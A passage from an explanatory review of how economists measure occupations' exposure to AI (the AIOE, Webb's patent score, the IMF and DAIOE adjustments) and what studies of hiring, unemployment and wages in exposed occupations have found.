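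Rai's figures allow an estimate of that extent. Manual ability correlates at -0.91 with the AIOE and at -0.83 with the task ratings. If manual content were all the two measures had in common, they would correlate at about 0.76 (0.91 × 0.83). They actually correlate at 0.86, and at about 0.45 after removing manual content. Most of the agreement comes from the divide between manual and other work. The rest could be a real signal about AI, or a finer distinction between types of mental work that has nothing to do with AI.

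Michael Webb's patent-based score ranks occupations very differently from the AIOE. Webb took verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list marine engineers, water treatment operators and astronomers among his most exposed occupations. Rai reports that Webb's score has a correlation of 0.03 with the AIOE and 0.13 with cognitive ability, and that its modest association with wages remains after controlling for cognitive ability.

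Webb's score also uses O*NET, so two measures can share a database and still disagree. Rai concludes that the cognitive pattern comes from asking people or language models for their judgment. That is plausible, since both may share the impression that AI is for office work. But the low correlation could equally mean that Webb's patent score is a poor measure. Matching pairs of words can miss context, and companies do not patent every use of AI. Rai acknowledges that the validity of Webb's score is untested.

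Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, compared 11 indices across 207 occupations and found that one component, which he calls general cognitive AI relevance, explains 62% of their variation. Several of the indices are variants of the same measure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 independent measures would be. A second component explains 15% and separates measures of assistance from measures of replacement. The AIOE falls among the measures of assistance, although Felten and colleagues designed it to be neutral between the two.

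Some studies nevertheless treat agreement between indices as validation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) supports its own scores by reporting a rank correlation of 0.84 with the AIOE across 193 occupations, though it notes that the two methods are structurally similar. The disagreements are more informative. Among these occupations, postal service clerks rank 16th on the AIOE but 159th on the new score, which is reduced for work that requires physical presence or personal contact. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) likewise gives its findings "added weight" because they hold across five exposure measures. This shows that the findings do not depend on the quirks of one index, but it cannot rule out an error that the indices share.

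### The case of telemarketers

Telemarketers ranked second from last in the 2017 draft and first in the 2023 language-modeling scores. Much of this reversal comes from the applications each version counted. Real-time video games and image recognition counted most in the draft, and telemarketers came last of all occupations when Felten and colleagues simulated advances in those two categories. They were not among the bottom ten for speech recognition. Language modeling barely counted in the draft but determines the entire 2023 score.

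The switch from a sum to an average probably also moved telemarketers, whose job depends heavily on speaking and listening, up the ranking. The survey that replaced the draft's matrix may have done so too.

Language models improved greatly between the two versions, but the 2023 scores do not measure that improvement. Several years before ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne had used a different method and given telemarketers a 99% probability of automation. Felten and colleagues suggest that software could listen to a call and prompt the telemarketer with replies, or make the call alone, and the occupation's first-place ranking is consistent with either.

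Measures that start from tasks can be just as sensitive to method. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading language models rate the same tasks under the same instructions. The highest model average for exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Their estimate of the effect on counties changed from significant and negative to insignificant and positive, depending on which model's ratings they used.

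## How others have used the scores, and what happened in exposed occupations

The AIOE does not show whether AI would help or replace workers, or how fast AI has improved. Economists have built adjusted versions to address each limitation. Others have used the original scores to study hiring, unemployment and pay in the most exposed occupations.

### The IMF's adjustment for complementarity

In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adjust the AIOE for complementarity, the extent to which AI raises the value of a worker's labor instead of replacing it. They reduce each occupation's exposure according to its potential complementarity, θ:

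C-AIOE(*k*) = AIOE(*k*) × [1 − (θ(*k*) − θmin)]

Here θmin is the lowest θ of any occupation. If it is 0.3, an occupation with an exposure of 0.8 and a θ of 0.3 stays at 0.8, while one with the same exposure and a θ of 0.7 falls to 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6). Exposure must be on a positive scale, because the formula would raise a negative standardized score toward zero instead of lowering it.

The inputs to θ are O*NET's ratings of working conditions and of the preparation a job requires. Routine work lowers θ. Face-to-face communication, responsibility for other people's safety, serious consequences of error and long training all raise it, on the reasoning that people will want a human in charge of such work even where AI could do it. θ should therefore separate judges from procurement clerks, whom the AIOE ranks next to each other.

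However, θ contains no information about AI. It rests on an assumption about which jobs people will keep for humans, and that assumption can be wrong. For example, companies already run driverless taxis, even though driving errors can kill people.

In 2025, the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) used AIOE and the IMF's complementarity index to label occupations. According to Putka and colleagues, PwC took the upper half of occupations by AIOE, rescaled the complementarity index to run from 0 to 1, and called occupations above 0.5 "augmented" and those below "automated". Occupations scoring 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get opposite labels although they barely differ on the index, and a job can be called "automated" even if nobody has automated it.

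### A dynamic index and three European countries

In *AI Unboxed and Jobs*, Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024) put measured progress in AI back into the index. Their dynamic AI occupational exposure index (DAIOE) gives every occupation a score for each year from 2010 to 2023. It covers nine of the AIOE's ten applications, omitting instrumental track recognition because they lacked benchmarks for it. The benchmark results come from the EFF's collection and from Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark scores.

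The authors first rescale the benchmarks with logarithms, as Felten and colleagues did for the 2018 version. They then follow the best result to date on each benchmark and average the yearly gains within each application. This gives a rate of progress y(*i,t*) for application *i* in year *t*. An occupation's added exposure that year, before one further adjustment, is

w(*k,t*) = Σⱼ [ r(*j,k*) × Σᵢ y(*i,t*) × x(*i,j*) ]

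where r is the ability's share of the occupation's total weight, as in the 2021 formula, and x is the link between application and ability. For x, Engberg and colleagues use the 2018 matrix instead of the 2021 survey, because they consider it a better record of what AI could do in the 2010s.

The further adjustment lowers the scores of jobs that require social skills, on the assumption that people will keep wanting human contact from clergy, chief executives and counselors. The authors chose the strength of the adjustment themselves, and it cuts the yearly score of the most social occupation by 31%. The DAIOE is the sum of these yearly scores.

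The DAIOE's 2018 scores correlate with the AIOE at 0.84. Social skills account for much of the difference. Among jobs with similar cognitive and physical demands, those that require more social skills score higher on the AIOE and lower on the DAIOE. Proofreaders rank first on the DAIOE in 2023, followed by mathematicians and mathematical technicians, who are only at the 68th percentile on the AIOE. Dancers rank last on both indices.

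Engberg and colleagues applied the index to employment records from Denmark, Portugal and Sweden that end in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They calculated each firm's exposure from its initial mix of occupations and compared it with the firm's later employment, allowing for sales, education, industry and location. The table gives their coefficients, where a positive number means that more exposed firms employed more people of that kind.

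| Workers | Denmark | Portugal | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | -0.01 (not significant) | -0.16 | 0.15 |
| Blue-collar | -1.32 | -0.86 | 0.29 |
| Clerical, service and sales | -0.02 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) | -0.13 (not significant) |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The authors conclude that AI exposure goes with more high-skilled office work and less blue-collar work. The blue-collar result does not hold for Sweden, where the coefficient is positive.

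Part of the pattern would probably appear even if AI had no effect, because the regressions compare employment levels between firms rather than changes within each firm. A firm that starts with many office workers gets a high exposure score and will usually still have many office workers years later.

The results for single applications are consistent with this. Exposure to video-game AI is associated with more blue-collar employment in all three countries. Engberg and colleagues suggest that this technology helps workers operate machinery remotely. But video games are the main application that the 2018 matrix links to physical abilities, so firms with many manual workers start with high scores for video-game exposure.

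### Hiring before ChatGPT

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, looked at changes within workplaces using nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They treated a firm's advertisements in one local labor market as one establishment, and left out the information and business services sectors, which sell AI to others. They measured each establishment's exposure as the average score of the occupations it advertised in 2010–12, then measured the change in its advertisements by 2016–18.

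They ran the analysis with three measures: the revised index that Felten, Raj and Seamans used in 2019, Webb's patent score, and "suitability for machine learning" (SML), for which online workers rated job descriptions against 23 criteria. The table shows the approximate percentage change that goes with one standard deviation more exposure, about the difference between finance and mining. The "same firm" columns compare only establishments of the same firm.

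| Measure | AI jobs advertised | AI jobs, same firm | Other jobs advertised | Other jobs, same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | +16.0 | +16.5 | -13.8 | -4.8 |
| Webb | +6.6 | +5.9 | -17.2 | -2.2 |
| SML | +3.8 | -3.0 | +7.0 | +1.0 |

With the Felten measure, exposed establishments advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs in every comparison. Webb's score gives similar but less stable results. SML gives no consistent pattern, so a researcher using only SML would have found no sign that AI reduced hiring.

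The timing of the decline in hiring supports a role for AI. Advertisements for AI jobs rose sharply around 2015. Exposure on the Felten measure had no clear relationship with non-AI hiring from 2010 to 2014, but was associated with a 12% decline from 2014 to 2018. Controlling for exposure to ordinary software hardly changed the estimates. Exposed establishments also dropped some of the skills they asked for and added others.

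Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI was replacing some tasks but was still too small to affect whole occupations or industries. Their employment estimates fit this conclusion. They also report no relationship with wages, but one of their estimates suggests otherwise. From 2010 to 2018, pay grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly in occupations one standard deviation higher on the Felten measure, with a standard error of 0.06. An estimate nearly three standard errors from zero would rarely arise by chance, although they made many such estimates. Its direction matches the 2017 draft by Felten, Raj and Seamans but not their 2019 paper.

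In an OECD study of 23 countries from 2012 to 2019, Georgieff and Hyee found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. Among occupations that use computers heavily, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. Among those with low computer use, there were signs that working hours grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. This may mean that workers with digital skills gain more from AI, but demand for computer-based work was also growing for other reasons.

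### Unemployment after ChatGPT

In August 2025, the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, divided occupations into five equal groups by AIOE and followed their workers. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labor force, and moves to less exposed occupations remained below their 2018 level. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment rose slowly whether or not they were in exposed occupations.

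The group repeated the analysis with four other measures. With two of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points relative to everyone else. Both measures used task ratings made by language models. Those ratings may better reflect what language models can do, or the differences may be noise.

These comparisons share a design with most studies of AI exposure after 2022. The researcher takes a fixed score and a date, usually the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and calculates

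effect = (change in high-exposure occupations) − (change in low-exposure occupations)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. Another advantage is that Felten, Raj and Seamans published the AIOE in 2021, so they could not have fitted it to what happened after ChatGPT.

The formula wrongly counts as an effect of AI anything else that affected the two groups differently after that date. With the Economic Innovation Group's figures, the effect would be 0.30 − 0.94 = −0.64 percentage points, which would mean that AI had protected exposed workers from unemployment. More likely, the labor market cooled, which usually hurts less educated workers first. The organization warns that differences in education could explain its results.

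Rai found that the AIOE closely tracks how cognitive a job is, so harm to office workers from high interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom could also be mistaken for damage from AI. The scores don't reflect AI's general progress, so all the information about timing comes from the date the researcher chooses.

### The returns to schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, October 2026) applies the same design to what employers pay for education and experience. It uses US survey data on hourly wages from 2018 to June 2026 to compare occupations in the top quarter of the AIOE, such as software developers and lawyers, with those in the bottom quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters.

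Before ChatGPT's release, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay among workers in the same exposed occupation. Afterward, the figure was about 6.9%. In the least exposed occupations, it stayed at about 1.7%. The estimated relative fall is 0.55 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.19.

In exposed occupations, the return to another year of experience rose by about 0.26 percentage points for workers three years into their careers, did not clearly change at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. A suggested explanation is that AI supplies the kind of knowledge that schools teach, making it less scarce, while judgment from practice becomes more valuable. Late in a career, some experience may be tied to older ways of working.

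The estimates pass several checks. The difference in returns to schooling between the two groups was stable before the release, and there is no effect when the start date is falsely set to January 2020. Leaving out computer and mathematical occupations, which had large layoffs, reduces the estimated fall in the return to schooling only from 0.55 to 0.49 points.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also ran a less reassuring check, comparing the second-lowest quarter of occupations by exposure with the lowest. Neither group is highly exposed, yet the relative return to schooling fell by a similar amount, and the fall began before ChatGPT. Returns in different kinds of occupations can evidently diverge without AI. The change in the return to experience did not appear in this comparison, so it is harder to explain in the same way.

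The estimated fall in the return to schooling also depends on how high earners' pay is handled. The survey does not report exact pay above a cap, which affects 11.5% of workers in the exposed group and 0.7% in the other, and the Census Bureau changed its method in April 2023. With the bureau's substitute values, the fall shrinks to 0.09 points. The paper's preferred method applies one cap throughout and estimates the wages above it statistically, which gives 0.53. This is reasonable, because the substitute values give all capped workers in a month the same pay and so erase differences by education. But the result then depends partly on a statistical assumption about unreported wages.

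The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI alone. The return to schooling fell by 0.91 points in the first year after the release, more than the average for the whole period, although AI was then far less capable and less widely used than in 2026. If the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues are used instead of the AIOE, the return to schooling falls by 0.42 points, but the early-career gain is much weaker. The schooling result therefore depends less on the choice of index than the experience result does.

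### Exposure and actual use

An occupation can be exposed even if nobody in it uses AI. In the job advertisements studied by Acemoglu and colleagues, the Felten measure explains about 2.6% of the variation among establishments in the growth of AI jobs, while each establishment's full mix of occupations explains 10%. Exposure predicts adoption on average, but it is a weak predictor of which workplaces will adopt AI. The advertisements also cover only employers that hire AI specialists, not those whose staff use a chatbot.

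Exposure and use can have opposite relationships with employment. Exposed establishments cut back on non-AI hiring, but establishments that advertised more AI jobs also advertised more other jobs. A study of exposure therefore cannot replace a study of adoption. The link between AI and other job advertisements doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may have more money to invest in AI.

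Studies of actual use have found small effects so far. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records. Chatbots were widespread and had changed workers' tasks, but the data ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 1%. According to the Economic Innovation Group, about 9% of US businesses told the Census Bureau in 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. About 27% of the firms using AI said it had replaced some worker tasks, while roughly 95% of firms reported no net effect on their number of employees.

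Average effects can hide losses for particular workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, but no comparable change among senior workers. If employers stopped hiring the least promising beginners, the remaining beginners would be better paid on average, which could explain part of the apparent rise in the value of early experience.

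Records of conversations with chatbots measure AI use by occupation more directly. Putka and colleagues value them as evidence of behavior but warn that chat is only one way to use AI at work. The records don't include robots or programs that process invoices unattended.

### The O*NET program's plans for its own indices

In their June 2026 review for the O*NET program, Putka and colleagues recommend that it develop 16 AI indices of its own. Most come in pairs, with one for automation, in which AI acts without human approval, and one for augmentation, in which AI assists a person who remains responsible.

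None of the 16 uses O*NET's 52 abilities. In their review, Putka and colleagues propose rating whether AI has the knowledge and skills a job requires, and whether it can perform the job's tasks. In the model of job performance they use, a worker's more basic characteristics affect performance mainly by helping the worker acquire knowledge and skills. They argue that measuring those characteristics would add little to an index that already covers knowledge and skills.

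Putka and colleagues also criticize measures that consider only tasks. Workers help colleagues, train beginners and cooperate in ways that task lists leave out, and the researchers expect AI to affect this part of work less. Research based on tasks may therefore have overstated how much of a job AI can do. Adding up separate tasks can also miss how the tasks depend on each other, so some of the proposed indices rate the occupation as a whole.

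According to the review, human raters are unlikely to supply good judgments, because few people know both a particular job and the current abilities of AI. Averaging many answers removes random errors but not misunderstandings that the raters share, and the survey behind the AIOE has the same weakness. Putka and colleagues propose using several language models as raters instead. This would make the scores easy to update as AI improves, which the AIOE's fixed survey does not allow. But Yin and colleagues found that language models can disagree widely about the same tasks. The models may also share errors of their own.
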